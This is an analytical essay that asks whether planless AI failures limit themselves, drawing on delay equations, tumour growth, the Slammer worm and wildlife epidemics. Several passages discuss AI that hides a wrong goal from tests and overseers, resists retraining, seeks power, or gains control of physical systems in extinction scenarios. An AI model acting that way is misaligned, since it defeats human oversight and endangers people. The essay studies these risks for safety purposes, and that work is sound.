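# Do planless harms burn themselves out? Cancers, bubbles, population booms and incoherent AI

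## The argument that planless harm burns itself out

A tumour grows because its cells keep dividing when they should stop, and if it kills the patient, it dies too. In a speculative bubble, people buy an asset mainly because they expect to sell it for more, which works until buyers run short and the price falls. An introduced species with plenty of food and few enemies can multiply for years and then crash, sometimes without human intervention. Ecologists have therefore argued over whether doing nothing is a sensible policy. A riot usually lasts hours or days, until the rioters go home or the police clear the streets.

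These cases suggest an argument about artificial intelligence. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a system that skilfully pursues a goal its makers did not intend. If AI systems instead fail in muddled ways that serve no goal, their failures might have more in common with bubbles than with wars, and might end for similar reasons. The argument has three premises:

1. The frequency premise: harmful processes that nobody directs usually stop without a plan to stop them.
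2. The ordering premise: they stop before they do irreversible damage.
3. The likeness premise: the limits that stop them also act on incoherent AI failures.

If all three premises hold, incoherent AI failures should usually end while recovery is still possible. No one writing about AI seems to have stated the full argument, but several writers have defended parts of it. The three-premise form is a reconstruction.

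The argument is comforting mainly because of the ordering premise, the claim that the process stops before it kills. The frequency premise is close to a truism for many processes, since nothing that grows by consuming something finite can grow forever, and even a tumour that kills its patient satisfies it.

The words "without a plan" also need clarifying. A process is self-limiting when its own effects slow or end it. This can happen through exhaustion, when the process uses up or destroys something it needs, or through a provoked response, when the harm causes others to act against it. A bubble that runs out of buyers ends by exhaustion. Police clearing a street is a provoked response, and the police plan it. The frequency premise still holds if it means only that nobody needed to have a plan ready before the trouble began. But then some of the argument's reassurance depends on people responding,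 and they may respond less if they believe the trouble will pass by itself.

### Planless, incoherent and wrong

A planless process is a harmful process that no agent directs toward the overall harm. Its parts may have no plans, like the cells of a tumour, or they may have plans of their own. A speculator plans to sell at a profit, and a rioter who breaks a shop window usually means to break it, but no one steers the bubble or the riot as a whole.

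An incoherent failure is an AI failure that serves no consistent goal, so that repeated attempts go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and several universities, give a deliberately silly example: an AI means to run a nuclear power plant, drifts off into reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. On another day the same system might run the plant well, or fail in some way that has nothing to do with poetry. (Their measure of incoherence is, roughly, the share of a model's error that varies from one attempt to the next.)

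An AI with a wrong goal fails in the same direction each time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, and that also came to treat collecting keys as a goal. Such an agent would presumably keep collecting keys even when it had more keys than chests. As *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) explains, a model that has learned the wrong goal stays competent, whereas models that fail to cope with new conditions in other ways act randomly or stop functioning.

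The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "convergent instrumental goal" for something that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses several candidates, including resources, information and the preservation of the final goal itself. A sufficiently capable agent that values keys has a reason to guard the keys it has, get hold of whatever produces more, and prevent anyone from retraining it to value something else. It would have these reasons even if it had no wish to harm people.

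An "accidental" failure is not necessarily planless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the word for any harm that designers did not intend, and points out that a system can carry out its assigned task effectively while producing consequences its designers wanted to avoid. Nobody intended the key collector's behavior either. In accidents like these the system is following a plan, so the burnout argument gives no reason to expect the harm to end on its own.

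Harm can also be planless without any incoherent behaviour. A thousand trading programs could each pursue a clear goal consistently and together cause a crash that none of them aimed at. That crash would resemble a bubble far more closely than the power plant accident does, although every program behaved coherently. The tumour, the bubble, the invasion and the riot all involve populations of cells, buyers, animals or people, rather than a single thing behaving erratically. The likeness premise therefore requires a lesson about populations to hold for a system that may go wrong alone, and only once.

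### Irreversible for whom

Damage is irreversible when the thing harmed cannot recover from it, and the irreversible threshold is the amount of harm beyond which it cannot recover. Applying either definition requires first specifying the thing harmed.

Whether harm is reversible depends on whether it is judged for a cell, a person, a species or a civilisation. A virus that bursts a cell in someone's throat destroys that cell permanently, but the patient may be back at work within the week. If the patient dies, the loss is permanent for that person but barely changes the size of the human population. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in 2025, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, considers a pathogen that kills 99.99 percent of people. More than 800,000 would survive, and he thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species.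 The damage would therefore be reversible for the species, but it may well be irreversible for civilisation. The survivors would be scattered over the planet, with hardly anyone left to run a hospital or a power grid, and whatever their descendants built might have little in common with what came before.

So the same epidemic could satisfy the ordering premise for the species, break it for nearly every patient, and leave it uncertain for civilisation. Discussions of AI risk often mix these levels. Insiders use "p(doom)" for their guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean human extinction by "doom" while others include wider losses. The claim that the species will survive is much easier to defend, but much less comforting, than the claim that most people now alive will.

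### The nearest published views

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher and later a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, comes closest to the likeness premise. In 2023 he proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, the hypothesis that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently. He argued that an AI narrowly pursuing the wrong goal could threaten humanity's existence, while one with no consistent goal would pose risks "more in line with industrial accidents or misinformation". He thought incoherent AI was more likely in practice. He did not argue that its failures would exhaust themselves, and he still wanted more work on preventing them.

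Hägele and colleagues take up the comparison with industrial accidents and add experiments. One of them went a little further in the comments on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. A critic had asked whether anyone should feel reassured by a model whose errors are almost entirely inconsistent. The author answered that this seemed "a much better position to be in", because any wrong goal the model pursued would not stay the same across copies or over time. The author also granted that things could still go wrong, and made an exception for models directly trained to pursue a bad goal. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* expects the wider claim to enter discussions of AI governance soon and calls for closer scrutiny.

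Vermeer's article in Scientific American comes closest to the ordering premise. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to look for ways AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They judged that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, but that engineered pathogens might be, as might a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. But Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". An AI would need to set itself the goal of causing extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after the humans who supported it were gone.

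An incoherent system might gain control of a chemical plant by accident, but it is hard to see how it would meet all four of those conditions by accident and keep meeting them for long enough. This supports the ordering premise, but only for human extinction, since the team deliberately set aside the collapse of societies and global catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities unintentionally.

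*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this argument some mathematical support. It studies AIs that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes, and establishes conditions under which sufficiently capable pursuit of such an objective provably leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. The danger comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". But a capable model that fails incoherently does not behave at random, so the result doesn't show that it is safe. Such a model may write working code, send well-formed instructions and do much else correctly before getting something badly wrong.

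Some of the most pessimistic writers also accept part of the argument. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that an AI able to kill every human is not the sort to make clumsy mistakes that give people a chance to shut it down, and that clumsy disasters almost always come from much weaker systems. These writers can therefore accept that muddled failures are survivable without being reassured, because they do not expect the AI that matters most to be muddled.

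### Why an incoherent process might be easier to survive

The strongest case for reassurance is that an incoherent system has no policy of protecting what it needs to keep running. If an agent pursuing a goal needed computers, electricity, money and the tolerance of its operators, it would have a reason to protect all of them. An incoherent system may fill the disk it runs on, spend its budget on pointless repeated requests, or delete a program it depends on, any of which would stop it.

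AI failures might burn out even faster than the biological cases. Every invading species descends from organisms that survived and reproduced, and that history has shaped all of its features. *The Resource Frame*, an essay on what AI does not inherit from evolution, argues that no comparable basic pressure leads AI systems to maintain themselves or gather resources for their own use. The essay acknowledges that they can still learn survival-oriented behaviour from their training data, so the tendency is weaker in AI but not absent.

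However, a process that stops because it has used up its supplies may have destroyed something people wanted to keep. A parasite that doesn't kill its host can feed on it for years. A tumour keeps growing even as it destroys the body it depends on, so it eventually kills the patient and stops growing.

Concealment also takes consistency. To hide a wrong goal, a system has to give the same false impression in every test and to every overseer until it no longer benefits from hiding. A system that fails differently each time will probably fail some of the tests, which gives engineers a failure to investigate. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a coherent but misaligned AI may seem cooperative until its objective and human interests diverge, while incoherence "will be obvious at every stage of development". "Obvious" is too strong, because a fault that occurs once in ten thousand runs may not appear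 in a thousand tests, even if the system conceals nothing, and an engineer who does see it may be unable to reproduce it.

The argument holds up best when someone is working to stop the harm. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine made of an enormous number of if-then reflexes that keep a house tidy. The machine reliably tends towards a tidy house, but no process inside it searches for ways to produce one, so nobody should expect it to discover strange new ways of tidying or to pursue tidiness dependably in unfamiliar circumstances. The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose an AI agent has started deleting a company's records and an engineer revokes its password. If the deletions served no goal, they may well end there. If the agent's goal was to destroy the records, it would look for another way to delete them, and the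 engineer would have to keep stopping it. A countermeasure that works once against an incoherent failure is likely to go on working, at least against that failure.

The strength of this argument depends on how incoherent AI systems really are. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists coherence, along with intelligence, agency and poor controllability, as part of a "recipe for existential danger". He would presumably agree that the recipe is weaker without coherence, but he also writes that long-term coherence rises as AI systems become more capable, because longer tasks require it. He also describes failures that begin senselessly but are carried out in an orderly way. For example, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players, and then set about winning.

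Nor does a messier system have to be a weaker one. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that the capability an entity brings to bear on an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently:

effective capability ≈ total capability × coherent fraction

If total capability grows tenfold while the coherent fraction halves, effective capability still grows fivefold. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a system could become less coherent and better at overcoming opposition at the same time. Sohl-Dickstein raises this possibility as one way his conclusion could mislead, and says that experiments should settle it.

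None of these reasons for comfort covers how much harm a single act can do. Hägele and colleagues observe that an AI's actions in the real world are often irreversible, so correcting its errors afterwards will often be impossible or impractical. The power plant in their example melts down even though the distracted AI operating it hides nothing, guards nothing and would not resist being unplugged.

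## What makes a process limit itself, and when the limit comes too late

Whether the ordering premise holds depends on timing. Since the 1830s, mathematicians have studied how population growth slows, and in their simplest equations the limit can take effect in time or too late.

### Three ways a process can end

A forest fire can end by exhaustion, when it has burned every tree within reach, or by a provoked response, when people see the smoke and put it out. It can also end through an outside change that the fire didn't cause, such as rain.

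A process that burns itself out usually stops before it has used up everything it feeds on. An epidemic, for example, usually dies down while some people are still uninfected, once each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

A process limits itself only if it exhausts what it runs on or provokes a response that stops it. A bigger fire uses up its fuel faster and sends up more smoke, which alerts firefighters, so the pressure on it to stop grows with the fire. Rain can also put out a fire, but it isn't self-limitation because the fire's size doesn't cause it. If a district's last five fires all ended in rain, that record mostly reflects the local weather, and people there should still worry about the next dry summer.

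In practice, the causes mix. A hard winter may kill a herd that would have survived if it had been well fed, which is roughly what happened to the reindeer of St Matthew Island. It can also be difficult to tell afterwards which cause was at work. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues' review of introduced species that multiply and then collapse, lists several mechanisms that produce the same rise and fall. Predators and diseases may begin to limit the species, it may outgrow what its environment can support, or the environment may change. The curve alone is therefore weak evidence of why the population fell or what it will do next.

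Harm can also continue after one process ends. Zebra mussels often boom in a new lake and then decline when a relative, the quagga mussel, arrives and outcompetes them. Strayer and colleagues report that in the North American Great Lakes, this replacement greatly increased both the total number of invading mussels and their effect on the rest of the ecosystem.

A fall in numbers may also be temporary. Code Red, a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet, infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Slammer Worm Dissection*, show it spreading again on 1 August. A process that has died down can return as long as it survives somewhere, in what epidemiologists call a reservoir, and still has something to grow on. A quiet fortnight isn't enough to show that either condition has gone, so it isn't enough to show that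 the process is finished.

### When the limit acts at once

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the standard equation for growth that cannot go on forever, the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the process at time t, such as the number of animals, tumour cells or infected computers. The left-hand side, dN/dt, is the rate at which N is changing. The growth rate r is how fast each member adds new members when the process is small and nothing holds it back. If r is 0.69 per day, the process doubles daily. K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity.

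The bracket slows growth as N rises. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N reaches half of K, each member adds only half as much as at the start, and when N reaches K, growth stops. A population that starts below K approaches it but never exceeds it, as Ruan (2006) explains in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*.

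The brake in this equation depends on the current size of the process. If the damage depends only on how large the process gets, the ordering premise depends on whether K is below D, the size at which the damage becomes irreversible. If K is below D, the process levels off while the victim can still recover. If K is above D, the process passes D before it levels off, and by then the victim can't recover.

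The equation allows the ceiling, K, to be higher than the threshold, D. K depends on what the process needs to grow, while D depends on how much the victim can lose. For example, the blood supply around a tumour might support two kilograms of growth in a part of the body where half a kilogram is fatal (these figures are invented).

The process might not appear to be slowing down when it crosses the threshold. If D is a tenth of K, each member is still adding new members at 90 percent of the full rate at that point, so a plot of the numbers would look very close to unlimited growth.

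### When the limit acts late

Most limits take time to act. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson was interested in water fleas, whose numbers can rise and fall repeatedly even in steady conditions. The number of eggs a water flea produces depends on how much food there was when the eggs were forming. By the time they hatch, other water fleas have released young of their own, and the food that seemed plentiful may be gone. In 1948 Hutchinson changed the logistic equation so that the brake responds to the size of the population a time τ (the Greek letter tau) earlier:

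dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t−τ)/K)

For water fleas, τ is the time between forming eggs and hatching them. For a riot, it might be the time police need to gather, and for a software fault, the time engineers need to notice, diagnose and fix it.

With a delay, the process can grow past its ceiling. How far past it can go follows in three steps, for a process that starts below K:

1. At a peak the process has stopped growing, so the bracket must be zero. That happens only if N was equal to K a time τ earlier. So the peak comes exactly one delay after the process passed its ceiling.
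2. During that delay the bracket can never be more than 1, because N is never negative. So the process grows at a rate of at most r.
3. Something that starts at K and grows at rate r for a time τ reaches K·e^(rτ).

This gives the overshoot bound:

peak ≤ K·e^(rτ)

Cao and Gard (1995), in *Ultimate Bounds and Global Asymptotic Stability for Differential Delay Equations*, proved a long-run bound of this kind for a wider family of equations. Their result also covers varying delays, with τ replaced by the longest delay that keeps recurring.

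The factor e^(rτ) is how much the process would multiply during one delay if nothing held it back. If it would double once in that time, the peak can be at most twice the ceiling, and if it would double three times, the peak can be at most eight times the ceiling.

Suppose a fault is spreading through a company's computers and the number of faulty machines doubles every day. The engineers will stop the spread when their figures show 100 faulty machines, but those figures are ten days old. On the day the hundredth machine fails, the figures still show none. By the time they show 100, the number can have doubled ten more times, which multiplies it by 1,024, so up to 102,400 machines could be faulty.

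This is an upper bound, because it assumes that nobody brakes for ten days. In fact, the engineers' figures start to climb towards the end of that time, so some braking begins sooner. If the spread starts from far below the ceiling, the equation gives a peak of about 377 times the ceiling, or 37,700 machines. (When many doublings fit into the delay, this late braking divides the bound by roughly e, or about 2.7.) A real spread might also run out of something else first, such as computers if the company has only 5,000.

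The peak could also exceed the bound, because the derivation assumes that r and τ stay fixed. If the fault disables the engineers' monitoring software, the delay gets longer as the damage grows.

In the same equation, the number of faulty machines then collapses. Once the engineers' figures catch up with the peak, the brake is so strong that the number falls to a tiny fraction of one, which in reality would mean none were left. Strayer and colleagues note that population models with long enough lags can produce a boom followed by extinction. Such a process satisfies the frequency premise because it wipes itself out. But if the company could recover from losing at most 1,000 machines, the ordering premise failed long before the collapse.

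The bound also gives a condition under which the ordering premise is safe. The peak is certain to stay below the irreversible threshold D if K·e^(rτ) is less than D, or equivalently if

τ < ln(D/K) / r

The right-hand side is the time the process would need to grow from its ceiling to the threshold at full speed. If the threshold is eight times the ceiling, that is three doublings, which take three days if the process doubles every day and three hours if it doubles every hour. Whether the police or the engineers respond in time therefore depends on how fast the process grows as well as on how quickly they usually act.

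The product rτ also determines what happens after the first peak. Ruan reports that if it is below about 0.37 (1/e, or about half a doubling during the delay), the population settles at its ceiling without swinging above and below it. Between 0.37 and about 1.57 (π/2, or a little over two doublings), the population swings, but the swings die away. The mathematician Edward Wright conjectured in 1955 that the population would settle from any starting point throughout this range. His conjecture went unproved for decades, but *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025) recounts how mathematicians proved it, including at π/2 itself. Above π/2, the population can keep booming and crashing indefinitely, with each crash followed by another boom.

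But even a short delay can destabilize some systems. *Analysis and Applications of Delay Differential Equations in Biology and Medicine* (Bani-Yaghoub, 2017) gives an example of an equation whose resting state becomes unstable with any delay, however short.

Hutchinson's equation can reproduce cycles like those the ecologist A. J. Nicholson saw in his laboratory sheep blowflies, whose numbers rose and fell every 35 to 40 days over nearly two years. But Ruan points out that it does so with a delay of about nine days, when the real delay was about fifteen. Baker and Röst (2019), in *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology*, describe a more basic criticism, that the equation has no separate terms for births and deaths and that Hutchinson inserted the delay without deriving it from what individual animals do.

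Baker and Röst propose an alternative model for cells on a grid. A cell takes a time τ to divide, then places its daughter in a neighbouring site if that site is empty; otherwise the division fails. The number of cells may fluctuate for a long time, but it never exceeds the number of sites, however long the delay. Growth is delayed but the limit is not, because a division succeeds only if the site is empty when the daughter is placed. Overshoot therefore depends on whether the delay is in the growth or in the limit. A program that writes junk to a disk has to stop when the disk is full, even if it writes slowly, but an engineer who relies on last week's disk report may stop it too late.

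A process may face a prompt limit and a late one at once, and the prompt limit can then make up for the late one. Ruan considers a population with two limits, one that responds to its present size and one that responds to its past size. If the prompt limit is at least as strong as the late one, the population settles at its resting level however long the delay. The equation also implies that, under this condition, a population that starts small never exceeds twice that level, far less than a factor of 1,024, because the prompt limit alone would stop it there. Anyone who wants to defend the ordering premise for a fast process should therefore look for a prompt limit, not just a strong one.

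### Harm that the size of the process does not show

So far we have assumed that the damage depends only on how large the process gets. That is reasonable for something like a crowd blocking a road, where traffic moves again once the crowd has gone, but wrong for harm that accumulates or is done in a single step.

Accumulated harm goes on adding up for as long as the process lasts, even while the process shrinks. In 1911 the US government released fifteen reindeer on St George Island, off Alaska, where lichen was abundant. By 1922 there were 222, after which the herd declined unevenly for decades. Watt, Jovanoski and colleagues, in *Application of a delayed logistic equation to a reindeer population*, start from an earlier model in which the reindeer eat away their own ceiling:

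dN/dt = aN(1 − N/K)

dK/dt = −bN

The first line is the logistic equation, with a in place of r. In the second, the ceiling falls at a rate proportional to the herd's size, because each reindeer eats lichen that doesn't grow back. With the values that best fit the island's records, the ceiling starts at 229 reindeer and b is about 0.084 per year. A herd of 100 lowers the ceiling by about eight reindeer a year. If half the herd dies, the remaining 50 still lower it by about four a year.

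The total damage in this model is b multiplied by the area under the population curve, so it depends on how long the animals are there as well as how many there are. A thousand animals for one year do less damage than a hundred animals for twenty. Most of the harm can therefore still be to come even if a process peaked early and has been shrinking ever since. In this model, the herd shrinks because the lichen it eats does, and both decline towards nothing together. The process limits itself by exhausting its food, so it stops only when the damage is complete.

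Watt and colleagues consider the assumption that lichen doesn't regrow the model's most serious simplification, since a grazed area recovers in ten to fifteen years and the records cover nearly forty. Damage that heals accumulates only if the process inflicts it faster than the victim repairs it, so a small enough process might do no lasting harm.

The paper's own contribution was to add a delay to the model. Without the delay, the model predicts that the herd peaks at 156 animals, well short of the 222 on record. With a delay of about two years, roughly how long reindeer take to gestate and mature, the predicted peak rises to 196, and the model also reproduces some of the later rises and falls. This is only one herd, but the delay that best fits its history is one biologists would have expected anyway.

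A single-step harm needs no growth. One action takes the victim past the irreversible threshold, as in the meltdown at the power plant run by a distracted AI. Someone can order an evacuation, but too late to prevent the meltdown. The values of r, K and τ don't matter in such cases, because exhaustion and provoked responses act only on a process that is still going, and after a single step there may be nothing left to stop.

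When a single action can cause a disaster, the risk depends on how likely each action is to cause it and how many actions there are. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a meltdown, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one meltdown in 10,000 actions is about 63 percent. The meltdown may come after 9,999 actions that went well. A valve that closes by itself when the pressure rises can still prevent the harm, but someone has to install it beforehand, so the process then stops because someone planned for it.

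### The Slammer worm

Several limits can act on the same process at very different speeds, as happened with the computer worm Slammer, also called Sapphire. Early on 25 January 2003 this worm, another self-copying program, began to infect computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw the worm used, but at least 75,000 vulnerable machines were still online. Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

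*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from traffic that reached several monitored parts of the internet. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. After about three minutes the growth slowed, because large parts of the network no longer had enough bandwidth to carry more copies. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines.

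Two shortages limited Slammer's spread. As fewer vulnerable machines remained uninfected, more of its copies went to machines that were already infected or immune, which is why the spread of such worms usually follows the logistic curve. Slammer also used up bandwidth. This limit took effect very quickly because every new copy competed with the existing ones for the same connections, and Moore and colleagues found that the worm "quickly interfered with its own growth".

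But the congestion that slowed the worm also caused most of its harm. Slammer carried no code for stealing or deleting data. It overloaded networks, which led airlines to cancel flights, cash machines to fail, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, to lose the use of their data-entry terminals. The worm reached its limit by doing damage, much as the reindeer of St George Island did by eating the lichen.

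The provoked response came within an hour, when many network operators began to block the worm's traffic. That is fast for human organisations, but at 8.5 seconds per doubling, a single infected machine could become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. More than 400 doublings would fit into an hour, so the overshoot bound for a one-hour delay is a number with well over a hundred digits. The worm never came near that bound because it ran out of computers to infect after about sixteen doublings, but the bound does show that the operators' response did not limit the worm's size. *Slammer Worm Dissection* reaches the same conclusion from the data, finding that blocking relieved the congestion but "did nothing to limit the worm's spread".

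The same operators might have coped much better with Code Red, which doubled about every 37 minutes. An hour's delay would have let it roughly triple.

They were also lucky that Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. *Slammer Worm Dissection* argues that if the worm had spread through the channels that carry web pages, blocking them could have done more harm than the worm itself.

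Slammer is an imperfect example of a planless process, because somebody wrote it to spread, although nobody steered it afterwards. Investigators found almost nothing about who wrote it or why. It is better evidence of how fast limits act than of how planless harms behave. It did no irreversible damage on a large scale, so in that sense the ordering premise held, but that was because the worm carried nothing destructive. With a few extra instructions, it could have erased the data on tens of thousands of machines before anyone could respond.

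Operators noticed the Slammer worm because its copies kept flooding their networks. Moore and colleagues estimate that if it had stopped spreading after ten minutes, just identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days. Many infected machines might never have been found, and the worm could have remained on them and done harm later.

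## Cancers and contagious disease: when the host survives

Most tumours slow down as they grow. A small clump of cancer cells can take oxygen and nutrients from the tissue around it, but a larger one depends on its own blood vessels, which often form poorly. Cells deep inside stop dividing or die, so a shrinking share of the tumour is still growing. This exhaustion begins long before the tumour reaches its maximum size.

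### Tumours that slow down and still kill

Cancer researchers often describe this slowing with the Gompertz curve, which takes its name from Benjamin Gompertz, an actuary who studied how death rates rise with age:

dN/dt = aN ln(K/N)

In a Gompertz tumour, the growth rate per cell is a·ln(K/N), where N is the tumour's size, K is its ceiling, a is a constant that sets the pace, and ln is the natural logarithm. This rate drops by the same amount every time the tumour doubles. The tumour has therefore slowed a great deal by the time it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, when a logistic process would have barely slowed.

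The early slowing may delay the patient's death without preventing it. The invented tumour from before could reach two kilograms but kills at half a kilogram. Between one gram and the fatal size, its growth rate per cell falls by more than 80 percent. If it was growing fast enough at one gram to double in 50 days, it needs about 930 days to become fatal, compared with about 450 if it had never slowed, so the patient gains roughly sixteen months. A Gompertz tumour gains mass fastest at K/e, which here is about 740 grams, so this one is still adding more grams each day than the day before when the patient dies.

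Tumours occasionally shrink or vanish without effective treatment, perhaps because the immune system has begun to attack them. Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *The devil in more detail*, put the frequency of such spontaneous regression at 1 in 60,000 to 100,000 cancer patients. This suggests that once a tumour is large enough to diagnose, the body's own response almost never ends it. The figure excludes any tumours that the immune system destroys before a doctor finds them, and nobody knows how many there are.

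Without treatment, what usually ends such a tumour is the patient's death, the very outcome that the ordering premise was supposed to rule out.

A patient's death from cancer doesn't make tumours in later patients any milder. Evolution inside a tumour favours the cells that multiply fastest, even though their descendants will die with the patient. Human cancers almost never spread to another person, so nearly every tumour starts afresh from the patient's own cells. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) mentions only a few exceptions in organ transplant recipients with suppressed immune systems and a small number of cancers that passed from mother to fetus.

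### Why a parasite might die out before its host

A contagious parasite has to keep spreading to new hosts, and each host it kills is one fewer to infect. For a parasite that lives in a single species, wiping out that species is the equivalent of a cancer killing its patient.

In the simplest models of epidemics this can't happen. De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction*, explain that these models always predict the extinction of the parasite before its host, provided that the parasite has only one host species and its spread depends on how densely the hosts live. The reasoning fits in one line:

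dI/dt = I(βS − m)

I is the number of infected animals, and S is the number of susceptible ones, which could still catch the disease. The constant β measures how readily an infected animal infects a susceptible one, and m is the rate at which cases end, by death or recovery.

Suppose the transmission rate β is 0.01 per animal per year and cases end at a rate m of 1 per year, so that a case lasts a year on average. Among 1,000 susceptible animals, each infected animal infects about ten others. Among 100, it infects about one, so the number of cases holds steady. Below 100, it infects fewer than one on average, so the number of cases falls and the disease eventually disappears. This is called density-dependent spread, because animals that live further apart meet less often, and it lets the disease die out while some hosts are still alive.

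But the threshold of 100 marks the point at which infections begin to fall, and animals go on dying after that. Those infected earlier are still ill and still infecting others, so the epidemic overshoots. If every case is fatal, the animals mix freely and none are born during the epidemic, the number left at the end satisfies

S_end = S_start · e^(−(β/m)(S_start − S_end))

With the same values of β and m, an epidemic that starts among 200 animals leaves about 41 survivors, and one that starts among 300 leaves about 18. For 1,000 animals, the equation gives 0.05 survivors, or effectively none. The larger population ends up with fewer survivors because it supports a larger epidemic, which reduces the number of animals further below the threshold.

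The equation allows a twentieth of an animal to survive the disease and repopulate the island. Real populations come in whole animals, so the result that the parasite always dies out first is less certain than it looks. Births reduce the overshoot, especially if the disease kills slowly enough for new animals to grow up during the epidemic.

The historical record is more encouraging than the arithmetic. In *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, McCallum and Jones (2006) acknowledged that disease had caused a number of extinctions, but they knew of none caused by a parasite confined to the species that died out. In those extinctions, the parasite usually had at least one other host that it harmed much less. This is some of the best evidence for the ordering premise, at least at the species level.

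### When contact does not fall with numbers

The term βS assumes that an animal has half as many infectious contacts when its population is half as dense. That is plausible for animals that bump into one another by chance. It is much less plausible for mating, because an animal may look for a partner however far it has to go. For a disease that spreads in this way, a better equation is

dI/dt = I(bS/N − m)

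N is now the total number of animals, so S/N is the susceptible share. The constant b is the number of contacts per year that could pass on the disease, and it stays the same whether animals are common or rare.

If b is 10 per year, each early case in a population of 1,000 leads to about ten more, as before. In a population of 100 it still leads to about ten, whereas density-dependent spread would have stalled. There is no longer a population size below which the disease must fade. Cases start to fall only when S/N drops below m/b, which here means that more than nine in ten animals are infected. When infected animals die, N falls too, so the susceptible share of the population can rise again and let the disease spread further.

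Epidemiologists call this frequency-dependent spread. Many diseases probably fall somewhere between the two equations, and McCallum and Jones note that transmission is rarely directly proportional to density. Lloyd-Smith, Cross and colleagues (2005), in *Should we expect population thresholds for wildlife disease?*, add that thresholds are hard to measure in wild animals, and that for some diseases theory gives no reason to expect one. The most direct way to learn whether a disease fades at low density is to wait until the population has shrunk, when it may be too late to help.

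### Reservoirs and small populations

De Castro and Bolker compared the theory with field studies of threatened species. In those studies, researchers most often attributed extinctions from disease to two other factors, a reservoir and a population that was already small when the disease arrived.

A reservoir adds a source of infection that doesn't depend on the threatened animals:

dI/dt = I(βS − m) + cS

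Here c is the rate at which each susceptible animal catches the disease from the reservoir. The new term doesn't contain I, so infections continue even when no animal in the population is ill. If c is 0.5 per year, each susceptible animal has about a 39 percent chance of catching the disease from the reservoir in a year, whether ten thousand animals are left or ten.

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians and disrupts the metabolism of the whole animal. It infects many species, some of which suffer less than others, and tadpoles often carry it with less harm than adults. It can also live in water, and biologists have reported it on crayfish and water birds. A frog species can therefore dwindle to its last few members while the fungus remains common around them.

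Patton, Lawrance and colleagues (2020), in *A transmissible cancer shifts from emergence to endemism in Tasmanian devils*, write that the fungus has caused or contributed to the extinction of dozens of amphibian species. An exact count is difficult because a species that nobody has seen for years may still survive. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Infection-induced host extinction*, cite a survey of 5,743 amphibian species, of which at least 9 and possibly 122 have gone extinct since 1980, from all causes. Biologists have since described thousands more species, so even the upper figure is incomplete.

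Sun and colleagues modeled when a fungus of this kind could eliminate a host by itself. Their model tracks healthy frogs, infected frogs and fungus in the environment, where the fungus can reproduce without frogs. Frogs infect each other less as their density falls, which in the simplest models prevents a disease from eliminating its host.

The reservoir can remove that protection. With the model's death and infection rates, a frog population free of the fungus sustains itself if births exceed 0.05 per frog per day. Once the fungus has filled the habitat, the frogs need about 0.088. A species with a birth rate between those figures would persist without the fungus but die out with it, and the fungus would then continue at its usual level. A fungus that lives outside its host can therefore eliminate the frogs without killing every one, as long as it keeps deaths slightly ahead of births. At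 the paper's own baseline birth rate of 0.55, the frogs survive.

Avian malaria and avian pox contributed to the extinction of 16 species of honeycreeper, a group of Hawaiian forest birds, according to Patton and colleagues. Mosquitoes transmit the malaria, and hardier birds can keep it circulating when the vulnerable ones are nearly gone.

A burrow can also serve as a reservoir, because mange mites that fall off one wombat can survive there for a while and infect the next wombat that uses it. Carver, Lewin and colleagues (2023), in *Density independent decline from an environmentally transmitted parasite*, followed a mange outbreak in central Tasmania for seven years. The wombat population fell by 80 percent and its range shrank by 55 percent. On average 27 percent of the wombats had visible mange, and this share rose slightly over the years. If the mites depended on a dense population,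 the decline should have eased as wombats became scarce, but it didn't.

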